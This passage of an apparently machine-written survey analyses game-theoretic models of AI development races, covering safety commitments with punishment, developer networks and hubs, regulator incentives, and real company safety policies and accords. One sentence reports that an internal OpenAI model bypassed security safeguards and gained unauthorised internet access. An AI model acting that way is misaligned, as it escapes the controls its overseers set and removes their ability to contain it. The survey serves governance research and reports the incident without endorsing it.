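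p_r > 1 − 1/s,

which is the group threshold. Without agreements, safe conduct spread only above 1 − 1/(3s). In the contest between PS and AU-out, the dilemma zone has disappeared.

In the innovation zone, AU-out takes over. At a 10% risk, two careless developers earn 69 each, so an AU-out developer in a population of PS earns more than its neighbours. The PS developers cannot punish it because it never made a promise.

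In the dilemma zone the direction reverses. A single PS developer in a population of AU-out developers is at no disadvantage, and it gains once there is a second. At a risk of 60%, with 100 developers and β = 1, it takes over the population about 26% of the time. A lone AS developer would earn 0.6 while each of the others earned 31, and would have almost no chance of taking over.

AU-in, which promises to be safe and then cheats, can still exploit AS-in, which keeps its promise and does not retaliate. AU-in earns a payoff of 61 against it. PS, which punishes cheats, behaves identically to AS-in as long as nobody cheats, so a population of PS can drift towards AS-in by chance and become easy to exploit. PS soon drives the cheats out again if punishing them reduces its own payoff only slightly.

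In the compliance zone, unsafe development does poorly with or without agreements. For example, at a risk of 90%, an AU-out developer among PS developers earns about 8, while the PS developers earn 51.

Han and colleagues report that AU-out prevails at low risk, PS in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out in the upper part and in the compliance zone. The payoffs explain the first two results but not the third. Above a risk of about 67%, no developer gains by exploiting a population of AS-out, so that population is stable once established. But PS is still risk-dominant over AS-out at almost any risk, because it wins every race between them. The third result may come from numerical error, because ordinary computer arithmetic cannot reliably distinguish the very small probabilities involved from zero. At a risk of 90% and β = 1, a lone PS developer takes over an AS-out population less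 than once in 10^300 attempts, and a lone AS-out developer takes over a PS population even more rarely. Which of the two prevails makes no difference to safety, since both populations play SAFE.

### Cheap and costly punishment

Han and colleagues compared two punishments that both reduce a cheat's speed by 1 (s_β = 1) but slow the punisher by different amounts. When the punisher loses 0.3 (s_α = 0.3), it slows to 0.7 and the cheat slows to 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. When the punisher loses 1 (s_α = 1), it stops completely, and the cheat continues at 0.5 and wins.

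They also ran the model without agreements, so that PS punished any rival that played UNSAFE. They suggest treating this version as a race in which every developer is forced to promise safe conduct. The table below gives the share of time that all developers are careless. The figures follow from the model's payoffs with β = 1, 100 developers and no cost of committing, but they are not taken from the paper.

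| Risk of a setback | Punishment | Without agreements | With agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cheap | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | Costly | over 99% | over 99% |
| 60% | Cheap | 1% | 1% |
| 60% | Costly | over 99% | 67% |

When punishing others does the punisher little harm, agreements make a difference only at low risk, where they let developers go back to being careless. This is the "escape from over-regulation" in the paper's title. When punishing does the punisher a lot of harm, agreements make no difference at low risk but help in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues found the same pattern across many values of s_α and s_β, and at β = 0.1 and β = 10. At risks of 75% and 90%, safe conduct prevailed with or without agreements.

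The 67% in the last row is almost entirely AU-in. A lone PS developer cannot displace these cheats, because punishing them halts its own work. Safe conduct returns only after the cheats drift to openly refusing agreements, which gives them the same payoff. Han and colleagues observe that costly punishment can let cheats survive, and suggest making breaches damage a developer's public reputation.

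A small fee for committing, ε in the model, might also work, because it helps to separate sincere developers from cheats. If each party to an agreement paid 1 per round, cheats who made agreements with one another would earn slightly less than developers who refused, and would tend to switch to refusing. The population would then be careless only about 6% of the time.

### Enforcement by an institution

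When an institution does the punishing, PS drops out, leaving four strategies. Han and colleagues tested sanctions of 1 and 0.5 for a range of speed advantages.

If the institution punishes all unsafe conduct, an unsafe developer moves at speed s − s_β and loses to a safe one whenever s is below 1 + s_β. Unsafe conduct then disappears at every level of risk, including levels at which developers would earn more by taking the risk. This happens for any speed advantage s below 2 when s_β = 1, but only below 1.5 when s_β = 0.5. The smaller sanction therefore over-regulates less, but it also does less to curb unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone.

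If the institution punishes only broken agreements, AU-out escapes punishment and spreads at low risk, as before. Above the group threshold, AS-in replaces AU-out because AS-in also plays UNSAFE against anyone who refuses an agreement. Cheats do worse than under peer punishment because the institution sanctions both parties when both break the agreement.

The sanction still has to be large enough to deter cheating. Suppose that carelessness doubles a developer's speed from 1 to 2 and the sanction reduces it by 0.5. A developer that breaks its promise then moves at 1.5 and still beats a partner that keeps its promise. Breaking the promise (AU-in) is risk-dominant over keeping it (AS-in) up to a risk of 78%, although safe conduct is better for developers once the risk reaches 50%. Han and colleagues leave the institution's costs to future work.

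### Why agreements help

The freedom to refuse explains only the results at low risk. In the dilemma zone, the results depend mainly on the assumption that committed developers play UNSAFE when their rival does not commit. If PS stayed safe against AU-out, it would always lose the prize and would spread only when the risk exceeded the old copying threshold of 78%.

PS resembles the CS strategy of the basic game, but a PS player learns before the race whether its rival is willing to be safe, so it never falls half a step behind one that openly refuses. This removes the main weakness of reciprocity in a short race.

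The agreement therefore works partly as a threat to race. Developers in the dilemma zone accept it because the alternative, mutual carelessness, gives them a lower payoff. Punishment is needed only to stop cheats from accepting insincerely. Without it, AU-in would exploit AS-in, and the population would be careless about 99% of the time at a risk of 60%.

### Testing the assumptions

The advantage of PS over AU-out does not depend on measuring success per round, unlike most of the results for sanctions and rewards. If developers compared their total earnings from the prize, PS would have the advantage at any risk above zero.

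The model covers only agreements between two developers. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results in larger races but leave agreements among many developers to future work. In a simple extension, all N developers must accept the agreement, and everyone plays UNSAFE if one refuses. PS then never earns less than AU-out in the same race, and it earns more when everyone is safe and the risk is above 1 − 1/s. The risk threshold stays at 33% for any number of developers, whereas without agreements it reaches 94% in a race of five.

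Unanimity is hard to get. If 90% of developers are willing to commit, all the developers in a race will agree 81% of the time when there are two of them, but only 59% of the time when there are five. An agreement among four of the five would not be enough, because the remaining developer could skip its precautions and take the prize.

PS also requires players to observe what their partners do. A refusal is easy to observe, but a breach may not be. By the same calculation as for the earlier punishers, a cheat beats a punisher that loses little by punishing, unless the punisher notices more than about 71% of the cheat's unsafe rounds. Companies that can inspect each other's products but not their internal tests might notice a much smaller share.

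Han and colleagues distinguish their proposal from soft law, meaning voluntary codes, guidelines and standards that governments cannot directly enforce. In their model, participants choose whether to join a commitment, but those who join and then break it must face a penalty. They write that legal contracts could secure compliance, whereas the Windfall Clause would need substantial new legal machinery. But they expect that a global race would need an international institution. A contract between companies in rival countries would be little use if neither country's courts could slow down the violator, or if the judgment came after the race had ended.

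A regulator might have more power if it controlled access to the prize. Han and colleagues point out that vaccine developers cannot collect their main reward until authorities approve the product, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually release its system without approval. Requiring approval would let a regulator withhold the reward, but the requirement would also apply to developers that had refused to commit, so the scheme would no longer be voluntary.

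The praise for AU-out at low risk depends on counting only developers' payoffs. In the earlier example, where harm to outsiders was ten times a safe developer's share of the prize, safe conduct was better overall at risks above 4%, but agreements would still let unsafe conduct spread at risks up to 33%. Punishing all unsafe conduct would prevent this if it burdened the punisher little, so the policy the paper treats as over-regulation would be better for almost the entire innovation zone.

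### Real commitments: are they conditional on rivals?

Anthropic's safety policy has moved from an unconditional promise to a partly conditional one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In the model, this corresponds to AS-out, a developer that stays safe without requiring anything of its rivals. When the risk is below about 67%, every other strategy can exploit AS-out. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 for much the same reason, that competitors might race ahead.

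Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains two commitments to delay models that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own if necessary until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will also delay if necessary, and it promises to match or exceed their precautions.

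Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is close to AS-in, and it includes the model's requirement that everyone take part. But no competitor has to accept anything, and Anthropic alone decides whether the condition holds, though it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, so it is not bound to become careless when others do. Its promise for when it is ahead has no counterpart in the model, where developers always start from the same position.

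Companies have also slowed down without waiting for an agreement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, until at least January 2027. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving later ones. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

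A developer in the race game that paused alone would lose the prize. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that unilateral steps can spread through a "Race to the Top". He says that when candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. The model lacks this imitation mechanism because it gives safe developers no hiring advantage. A large enough advantage would make carelessness less attractive to copy. However, Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruitment, and he concedes that competition also pushes companies in the opposite direction.

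The closest thing to a joint agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, internal checks on those controls, independent audits and oversight by a board committee. It describes no provision that releases a company if another signatory fails to comply, so the accord lacks the threat that makes agreements spread in the model. The accord also does not bind other developers, and all six companies are American.

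### Can anyone see a breach?

Some breaches are becoming easier to see. Anthropic's current policy provides for redacted public risk reports and for outside reviewers who can publish their disagreements. Staff can report violations anonymously. If the company confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must tell its board and may, but need not, tell the public. Roughly once a year, a third party will check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether the results were safe. Amodei adds that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees.

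The signatories of the White House accord also promised external audits, but according to Mascellino, the auditors report to a committee of the audited company's own board. A rival playing PS might not learn of a breach, and certainly would not learn of it by the next round.

### Can anyone punish one?

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could make it easier to define a breach, but the accord gave neither the other companies nor the government a way to slow down a violator.

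Anthropic's policy relies on the company to correct its own violations. Its board can also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and Anthropic must publish any changes. A developer in the model cannot rewrite a promise during the race, whereas Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy in 2026 alone. Some of the changes were minor or strengthened oversight, but a rival can put little trust in a commitment that the company can revise. Critics, customers and employees may still punish a company that backs out, perhaps severely, but they would not impose the predictable loss of speed that deters AU-in.

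Laws may eventually provide stronger enforcement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that companies' safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei now wants federal legislation covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. Lotz reports that Amodei would let states impose stricter rules in most areas.

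Such a law would bind developers that had never promised anything. In the commitment model, this is the unconditional punishment Han and colleagues wanted to avoid, and it makes developers worse off only in the innovation zone. The case for the law is therefore strongest if frontier AI is too risky to fall in that zone, or if much of the damage from an accident would fall on people outside the race.

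## Networks of developers and unequal influence

A law that binds every developer might be unnecessary if most developers followed the example of a few. The models described so far cannot show whether this would happen, because in them any developer may race against and copy any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues placed developers in a network, where each one races against and copies only its neighbours.

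### Lattices and scale-free networks

If every developer is a neighbour of every other, the network is equivalent to the fully mixed population of the earlier models. In a square lattice, each developer has four neighbours, like a square on a chessboard that shares its sides with four others. In a scale-free network, most developers have only a few links, but a small number, called hubs, have very many.

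Cimpeanu and colleagues grew scale-free networks in two ways. In the Barabási–Albert model, developers join one at a time, and each newcomer links to two existing developers, preferring those that already have many links. In the Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin model, a newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the developers at both ends. This produces a clustered network, in which a developer's rivals are often rivals of each other. Developers average four links in both models, as in the lattice.

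The fully mixed population has 100 developers, the lattice 1,024 and the scale-free networks 1,000. Each developer starts as AS or AU at random, and there are no CS developers. Each runs a separate race against every neighbour and adds up its payoffs. Developers change strategy only by copying neighbours, using the Fermi rule with β = 1. The scale-free results come from 25 simulations on each of ten networks for every combination of settings.

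### Short races

The lattice made almost no difference, except that slightly more developers were safe near the copying threshold. A lattice in which each developer had eight neighbours gave similar results. Safe developers in a lattice can form blocks and benefit from one another, but they are vulnerable at the edges of those blocks. In the worked example, with a 50% risk of a setback and a 50% chance of detection per round, a safe developer on a straight edge has three safe neighbours and one careless one, and earns about 155. The careless neighbour earns about 190.

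Scale-free networks greatly reduced unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, and clustered scale-free networks reduced it further. The effect was largest in the upper part of the zone and small near its lower end, so Cimpeanu and colleagues still recommend regulating short races there.

### Why hubs favour safety in short races

Physicists had already found this effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, explain that a hub earns a high payoff because it plays many games, so its neighbours copy it whether it cooperates or defects. A cooperating hub then profits from its imitators, while a defecting hub runs out of cooperators to exploit.

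The next table applies their explanation to the race game, showing the total income per round of a hub with 40 links. The figures follow from the model's payoffs at a 50% risk and a 50% chance of detection, but they are not from either paper.

| | Half its neighbours are safe | All its neighbours have copied it |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe hub** | 1,056 | 2,040 |
| **Careless hub** | 2,277 | 1,530 |

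The careless hub does better at first, but it loses a third of its income as its neighbours become careless too. The safe hub's income nearly doubles. A neighbour with only two links can earn at most 151, so small developers follow whichever hub they are next to. When the two hubs eventually compare incomes, the careless one copies the safe one, and its followers become safe too.

The contest between hubs therefore depends on whether a safe neighbourhood earns more than a careless one. When the hubs are the same size, safety wins above a risk of about 33%, the group threshold, rather than 77%, the copying threshold. But hubs differ in size, and a careless one can win if it has enough extra links. At a risk of 40% it needs about 11% more links than its safe rival, at 50% it needs a third more, and at 65% it needs 90% more. This probably explains why scale-free networks help so little near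 the bottom of the dilemma zone.

The process can also be slow. In one simulation by Szolnoki and colleagues, the last defecting hub switched to cooperation only after about 16,000 rounds. In each round, every player had on average one chance to copy a neighbour. If developers reconsidered their conduct once a month, 16,000 rounds would take more than 1,300 years.

### Long races

Cimpeanu and colleagues found that scale-free networks can make developers less safe in long races when the chance of detection is 60%. The average payoffs per round at a 10% risk of a setback are as follows.

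| | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| **AS** | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| **AU** | 0.86 | 1.15 |

Always playing safe (AS) earns a developer more than always playing unsafe (AU), whichever of the two its rival does, so a well-mixed population becomes safe. But two AU developers earn more than two AS developers. This makes the race a Prisoner's Dilemma in which unsafe development is the cooperative choice, and hubs promote it for the same reason that they promote safety in short races. This counts as a benefit in the study because welfare is measured by developers' income.

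Unsafe conduct also increased somewhat at risk levels where developers would earn more by being safe. At a risk of 30%, two unsafe developers earn only 0.90 each. But an unsafe hub with 40 unsafe neighbours earns 36 in total, more than any of its small neighbours and more than a safe hub with 35 safe neighbours. A hub's unsafe conduct can therefore persist because of the hub's size, even when that conduct is worse for everyone in its neighbourhood.

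### Making the best-connected developers safe

Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested what happens if some developers are fixed as always safe and never copy anyone. They started with the developer with the most links and worked down until they had fixed the top 10%. In short races at a 50% risk, safety rose sharply as they fixed the most connected developers, rose less as they moved on to those with fewer links, and then levelled off. When they fixed the same developers in reverse order, the early sharp rise disappeared. In a fully mixed population, fixing 10% of developers had very little effect on the rest.

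In the innovation zone, at a risk of 10%, unsafe behavior declined much more gradually. The team concludes that regulators who do not know the risk could require a few hubs to act safely with little loss of innovation.

In long races, when the largest hub (a single developer, 0.1% of the population) was fixed to always be safe, nearly all developers became safe in most runs. This happened both at a risk of 30%, where safety is better for developers, and at 10%, where the model favours risk-taking.

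The payoffs suggest why long races are much easier to influence. If every developer is careless except one safe hub with 40 links, the hub earns a total of about 82 in the long race at a 30% risk. A neighbour with two links earns less than 2, so the hub's neighbours copy it immediately. In the short race at a 50% risk, the hub loses every prize and earns only 72, while the neighbour earns 114. Such neighbours would start to copy the hub only if it had at least 64 links, or about 190 if nobody detected unsafe conduct. The simulations avoid this difficulty because they start with a random mixture of safe and careless developers. Making a hub permanently safe may have much less effect in an industry where every other developer is already careless.

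Subsidising the hubs does not solve the problem either. When some of the fixed hubs received so much extra income (10 million per round) that their neighbours would always copy them, safety improved only slightly. One likely reason is that the neighbours do not receive the subsidy themselves, so once they become safe, they lose races to their other rivals and look unsuccessful to developers further away.

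Developers with a fixed strategy also have more influence because the others never try a new strategy spontaneously. If one developer is permanently safe, the population can never become wholly careless, and if it becomes wholly safe, it stays that way. If developers occasionally tried carelessness, the hub would repeatedly have to bring them back to safe behaviour.

Influence looks much weaker when rivals calculate their best response instead of copying. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equally capable laboratories that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the illustrative scenario, all three spend 50% and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one laboratory cuts its share almost to zero, the others cut theirs only to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. If a common rule imposed the same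 near-total cut on all three, the probability would fall to 6%. One laboratory's restraint achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would. The assumptions behind these probabilities are speculative, but the comparison shows how much the single-hub result depends on imitation.

### Total income or income per race

Hubs are influential in these simulations because their income is added up across many races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues repeated the simulations with each developer's total income divided by its number of links, most of the benefit of scale-free networks disappeared. The results resembled those for lattices and full mixing, and under some long-race conditions scale-free networks produced more undesirable carelessness than either.

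A hub's choice can depend on whether developers compare total payoffs or payoffs per race. Suppose that a safe hub has 39 safe neighbours and one careless neighbour, whose only other rival is also safe. The hub earns 1,991 in total and the careless neighbour earns 151, so a hub that compares totals has no reason to change. Per race, however, the hub earns about 50 and the neighbour about 76, so a hub that compares payoffs per race copies the neighbour.

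Szolnoki and colleagues studied the range between these two extremes. If a player with k links earns a total of P, others judge it by

αP + (1 − α)P/k,

so that α = 1 counts total income and α = 0 counts income per game. At α = 1, cooperation dominated for every temptation to defect that they tested, up to twice the reward for mutual cooperation. At α = 0, it practically died out once the temptation exceeded 1.2 times that reward. In between, cooperation declined steadily as α fell. Cooperators still held most of the hubs even when α was close to zero, but they lost them to defectors more and more often and so could not spread cooperation reliably.

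Participation costs can have the same effect. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda charged players for every game they played. When everyone has the same number of links, the charge lowers all incomes equally and doesn't change the outcome. In a scale-free network, hubs pay the most because they play the most games. The advantage of scale-free networks in supporting cooperation began to shrink when the charge reached about a quarter of the reward for mutual cooperation, and disappeared when the charge equalled the reward. Players with few links then did better than hubs, and hubs copied them.

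In the race game, a cost per race could lead a safe hub to become careless. The safe hub that earned 1,056 with half its neighbours safe would make a loss if entering each race cost more than about 26 per round. At a cost of 30, it would lose 144 and copy a small careless neighbour, while the careless hub would still earn 1,077.

### Do real developers resemble hubs?

Cimpeanu and colleagues point out that some companies compete in more markets than others, but the evidence they cite for highly unequal networks concerns collaboration, such as alliances between firms and co-authorship among scientists. A company with many partners does not necessarily have many rivals, and partners may have different reasons to copy it than rivals would.

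The model also lets a hub enter 40 races and run at full speed in all of them. A real company has to divide its engineers and computers among its projects. Gan notes that even within one laboratory, research, safety work and services to customers compete for the same chips. A company that entered more races without more resources would fall behind in some of them, and its total income might hardly grow. Large companies do have more resources, but then their influence comes from wealth, and the number of races they enter is a poor measure of that wealth.

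It is also unclear which kind of success developers copy. A start-up might imitate a giant for its wealth and fame, as the model assumes, but the start-up's investors might care more about the return on each dollar, which is closer to income per race. The model also requires a hub to behave the same way in every race, whereas a company could be careful with medical software and careless with a chatbot.

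A scale-free network poorly describes the few companies at the frontier, because they all race against one another and so have the same number of links. The results might apply better to the wider industry of firms that build specialised products. Even there, other features of the network matter besides the number of hubs. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) found that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma also depends on clustering and on whether hubs link to other hubs.

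Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest reducing the tensions of a race by making the network more diverse, for instance by changing who interacts with whom or who has access to information. This seems premature because so much of the benefit depends on adding up income. More diversity could give a few companies more influence without making anyone safer, and in long races it could spread carelessness.

### Differences in speed, resources and beliefs

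Developers can also differ in capability, money or beliefs about risk. Models of these differences mostly assume that developers choose their best response to rivals instead of copying them.

A lead can make a developer more careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what is safe. In one equilibrium, called pacing, the firm behind advances at full speed, while the leader goes some distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium is racing. At intermediate levels, pacing is also an equilibrium, and when the danger is high, it is the only one. Pacing is harder to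 sustain if firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

However, seeing a rival's progress does not always help. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states with different research capabilities, each of which must sacrifice some performance to be safe. The states compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they learn that they are close. Overall, publishing capabilities reduces the risk unless a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. The race game of Han and colleagues is an extreme case of this exception, since a developer half a step ahead always takes the whole prize.

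The effect of falling behind also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that if the rivalry is moderate or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of this work as showing that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high, which suggests that a very hostile state may become more dangerous as it falls further behind.

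These results make it hard to decide which developer to help. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that supporting the one that takes safety most seriously can backfire. In its model, two developers divide computing power between safety and performance, and the more cautious one believes that safety is harder to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more cautious developer is better than subsidising its rival when their beliefs are very far apart. When their beliefs differ only somewhat, this subsidy often reduces safety, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. If caution instead means expecting a disaster to do more harm, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious developer. The subsidy relieves some of the pressure on that developer to cut corners, and its cautious rival gives up less safety in response.

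A developer's confidence in its own safety can also make it race harder. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the Saviour's Trap. A developer thinks its own system would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with the lower probability π_rival. If the prize is worth V, entering costs I and a disaster costs D, the gain from leading rather than following is

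π_self·V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

The last term is an extra reason to race that comes entirely from distrust of the rival. If the loss from a disaster would be ten times the value of the prize, and the developer puts its own chance of being safe at 90% and its rival's at 80%, the last term equals the value of the prize. If each developer thinks it is safer than the other, at least one is wrong, but both have a stronger reason to win the race.

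## Regulators and users as players

In the models so far, any institution that punishes careless developers does so reliably, and users make no choices. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) drop both assumptions. They point out that regulators may be self-interested, especially if a government delegates enforcement to private, for-profit audit firms. Their model has separate populations of users, developers and regulators, whose members copy the more successful members of their own population.

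### The three-player game

Each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator, drawn at random. The user either trusts and adopts the AI system or doesn't adopt it. The developer either complies with safety rules, at a cost c_P, or ignores them at no cost. The regulator either enforces the rules, at a cost c_R, or fails to enforce them properly.

A safe product is worth b_U to a user who adopts it, and an unsafe one is worth εb_U. An unsafe product is therefore half as useful if ε is 0.5, and harmful if ε is negative. The developer earns b_P and the regulator earns b_R only when the user adopts, as if the regulator charged a fee on each sale. When an enforcing regulator meets a developer that broke the rules, the developer loses u and the regulator spends a further v on punishing it.

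| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Complies | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Trusts | Complies | Cuts corners | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| Trusts | Breaks rules | Enforces | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| Trusts | Breaks rules | Cuts corners | εb_U | b_P | b_R |
| Stays away | Complies | Enforces | 0 | −c_P | −c_R |
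| Stays away | Complies | Cuts corners | 0 | −c_P | 0 |
| Stays away | Breaks rules | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −c_R |
| Stays away | Breaks rules | Cuts corners | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In their main simulations, Alalawi and colleagues set b_U, b_P and b_R to 4, c_P and v to 0.5, and u to 1.5. The cost of enforcement, c_R, is either 0.5 or 5. The examples below use c_R = 0.5 unless otherwise stated.

### Why enforcement collapses

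Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who comply and z the share of regulators who enforce.

A user who trusts gets b_U from a compliant developer and εb_U from any other, while a user who stays away gets nothing. Trust therefore spreads when

y + ε(1 − y) > 0.

This always holds if ε is positive. If ε is −0.5, more than a third of developers must comply.

A developer that complies always pays c_P. It avoids the penalty u only when the user trusts and the regulator enforces, which happens in a fraction xz of encounters. Compliance spreads when

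u·x·z > c_P,

so with these values xz must be above one third.

A regulator that enforces pays c_R every time, plus v whenever a trusting user meets a developer that broke the rules. It receives the fee b_R whether or not it does its job, so the fee cancels out. Compared with cutting corners, enforcement changes its payoff by

−c_R − x(1 − y)v,

which is always negative. The penalty u does not appear in this expression, so no penalty on developers, however severe, gives a regulator a reason to impose it.

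Suppose that all users trust, 90% of developers comply and 90% of regulators enforce. A developer gains 0.85 by complying, but a regulator loses 0.55 by enforcing, so enforcement declines. When fewer than a third of regulators enforce, compliance begins to decline as well. With a penalty ten times as large, compliance would not begin to decline until only about 3% of regulators enforced. Under the replicator equation, enforcement still falls to that level, but takes about twice as long as it does to fall to a third.

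Users' eventual behaviour depends on ε, which measures how much unsafe AI benefits or harms them. If unsafe AI still benefits them, all users adopt it and no developer makes it safe, but if it harms them, none adopt it.

### Paying regulators to catch offenders

One remedy is for the government to pay a regulator b_fo for each offender it catches. The regulator's gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v).

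This can be positive when many developers break the rules, but it falls to −c_R when none do. The next table shows the problem for a reward of 2 when all users trust. The last column shows the second remedy, in which users trust only regulators with a good reputation and the government pays no reward.

| Developers who comply | No remedy | Reward of 2 | Conditional trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
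| 50% | −0.75 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 90% | −0.55 | −0.35 | 3.45 |
| All | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

With the reward, regulators gain from enforcing the rules only while more than a third of developers break them. When regulators start enforcing, developers begin to comply. Once too few developers are breaking the rules, regulators stop enforcing, and developers start breaking them again. Alalawi and colleagues found these cycles in their simulations for very large populations. In other runs with different starting conditions, trust never developed and nobody complied or enforced.

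When all users trust, the equations produce closed loops whose size depends on where the population starts, not the stable limit cycle the paper describes. Over a full loop, the share of developers who comply averages 1 − c_R/(b_fo − v), or two thirds here, and the share of regulators who enforce averages c_P/u, or one third. A heavier penalty on developers would therefore reduce average enforcement and leave average compliance unchanged. To raise average compliance to 95%, the government would have to offer regulators 10.5 per offender, 21 times the cost of enforcement.

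Alalawi and colleagues also say that, when unsafe AI harms users, it is stable for users to trust, developers to comply and regulators not to enforce the rules. This appears to be a slip, because by their own equations a developer in that state would gain c_P by breaking the rules.

### Users who trust only reputable regulators

In the second remedy, everyone can see whether a regulator does its job, and users adopt a product only if its regulator does. A regulator that cuts corners then loses its fee, so the gain from enforcing becomes

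−c_R + b_R·x + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v).

When everyone cooperates, the last term is zero and the regulator gains b_R − c_R by enforcing. If b_R > c_R, the regulator still benefits from enforcing when no offenders remain, which is when the reward fails. In this state, a developer gains u − c_P by complying, and a user gains b_U by trusting. Full cooperation is therefore stable when b_R > c_R and u > c_P.

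It may still be hard to reach. If nobody complies or enforces, the first regulator to start enforcing will benefit only if more than about 14% of users are ready to trust a reputable regulator.

The next table compares the long-run results in populations of 100 with β = 0.1 and rare experiments. The percentages follow from the model's payoffs and are not from the paper, but they agree with the pattern Alalawi and colleagues report.

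| | Unsafe AI is useful (ε = 0.5) | Unsafe AI is harmful (ε = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | Users trust, nobody complies or enforces: 99% of the time | Nobody trusts, complies or enforces: 98% |
| Reward of 2 | All users trust, developers comply 67% of the time | Nobody trusts, complies or enforces: 98% |
| Conditional trust | Everyone cooperates: over 99% | Everyone cooperates: over 99% |

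The reward fails completely when unsafe AI is harmful, because every cycle includes a period when developers break the rules, and users then leave. Without users, regulators have no sales to inspect, so they catch no offenders.

Conditional trust fails if enforcement is too expensive. When c_R is 5, a regulator loses 1 by enforcing even if everyone cooperates. Alalawi and colleagues found that if unsafe AI was harmful, trust and safety never emerged at this cost. If unsafe AI was useful, conditional trust led to less adoption than unconditional trust, because users turned down products that would have done them some good. A large enough reward for catching offenders restored some enforcement, but it rose and fell in a cycle.

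### Who keeps watching the regulators?

Users in this version can trust conditionally or stay away, but they cannot trust everyone. The omission matters because, when all regulators enforce, users who trusted everyone would do just as well as those who check reputations, so checking could disappear by chance. Regulators could then skip enforcement without losing their fees.

Adding unconditional trust to the model cuts the time the population spends fully cooperative from over 99% to about 40%, with ε = −0.5, no reward, and users equally likely to try each alternative. For nearly half the time, nobody trusts, complies or enforces. Punishers in the commitment model could disappear in the same way. Any cost of looking up a regulator's record would reduce cooperation further.

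The model also assumes reputations are accurate, free and available before every decision. Alalawi and colleagues suggest ways to come closer to this, such as a public register of the evaluations each AI system has passed. They also suggest that regulators announce their planned tests. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) makes the media responsible for investigating, while *Trust or Check?* (2026) lets users monitor products themselves. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play the three roles.

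Even with perfect information, conditional trust gives a regulator a reason to enforce the rules only if its income depends on adoption. An agency with a fixed budget from taxes would keep its money when users stayed away, so enforcement would again only cost it money. A government could link the budget to the quality of enforcement, but only if it could judge that quality. Alalawi and colleagues describe their first remedy as rewarding regulators that "do a good job", but in the model the government pays only for catching offenders, so a regulator that deters every offence gets no reward.

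### What is missing without a race

Developers in this model don't compete with one another. A developer's income depends on its user and regulator, and no rival can take a prize from it. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not fully capture the race between AI companies. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* still lists the joint dynamics of firms, users and regulators as an open question.

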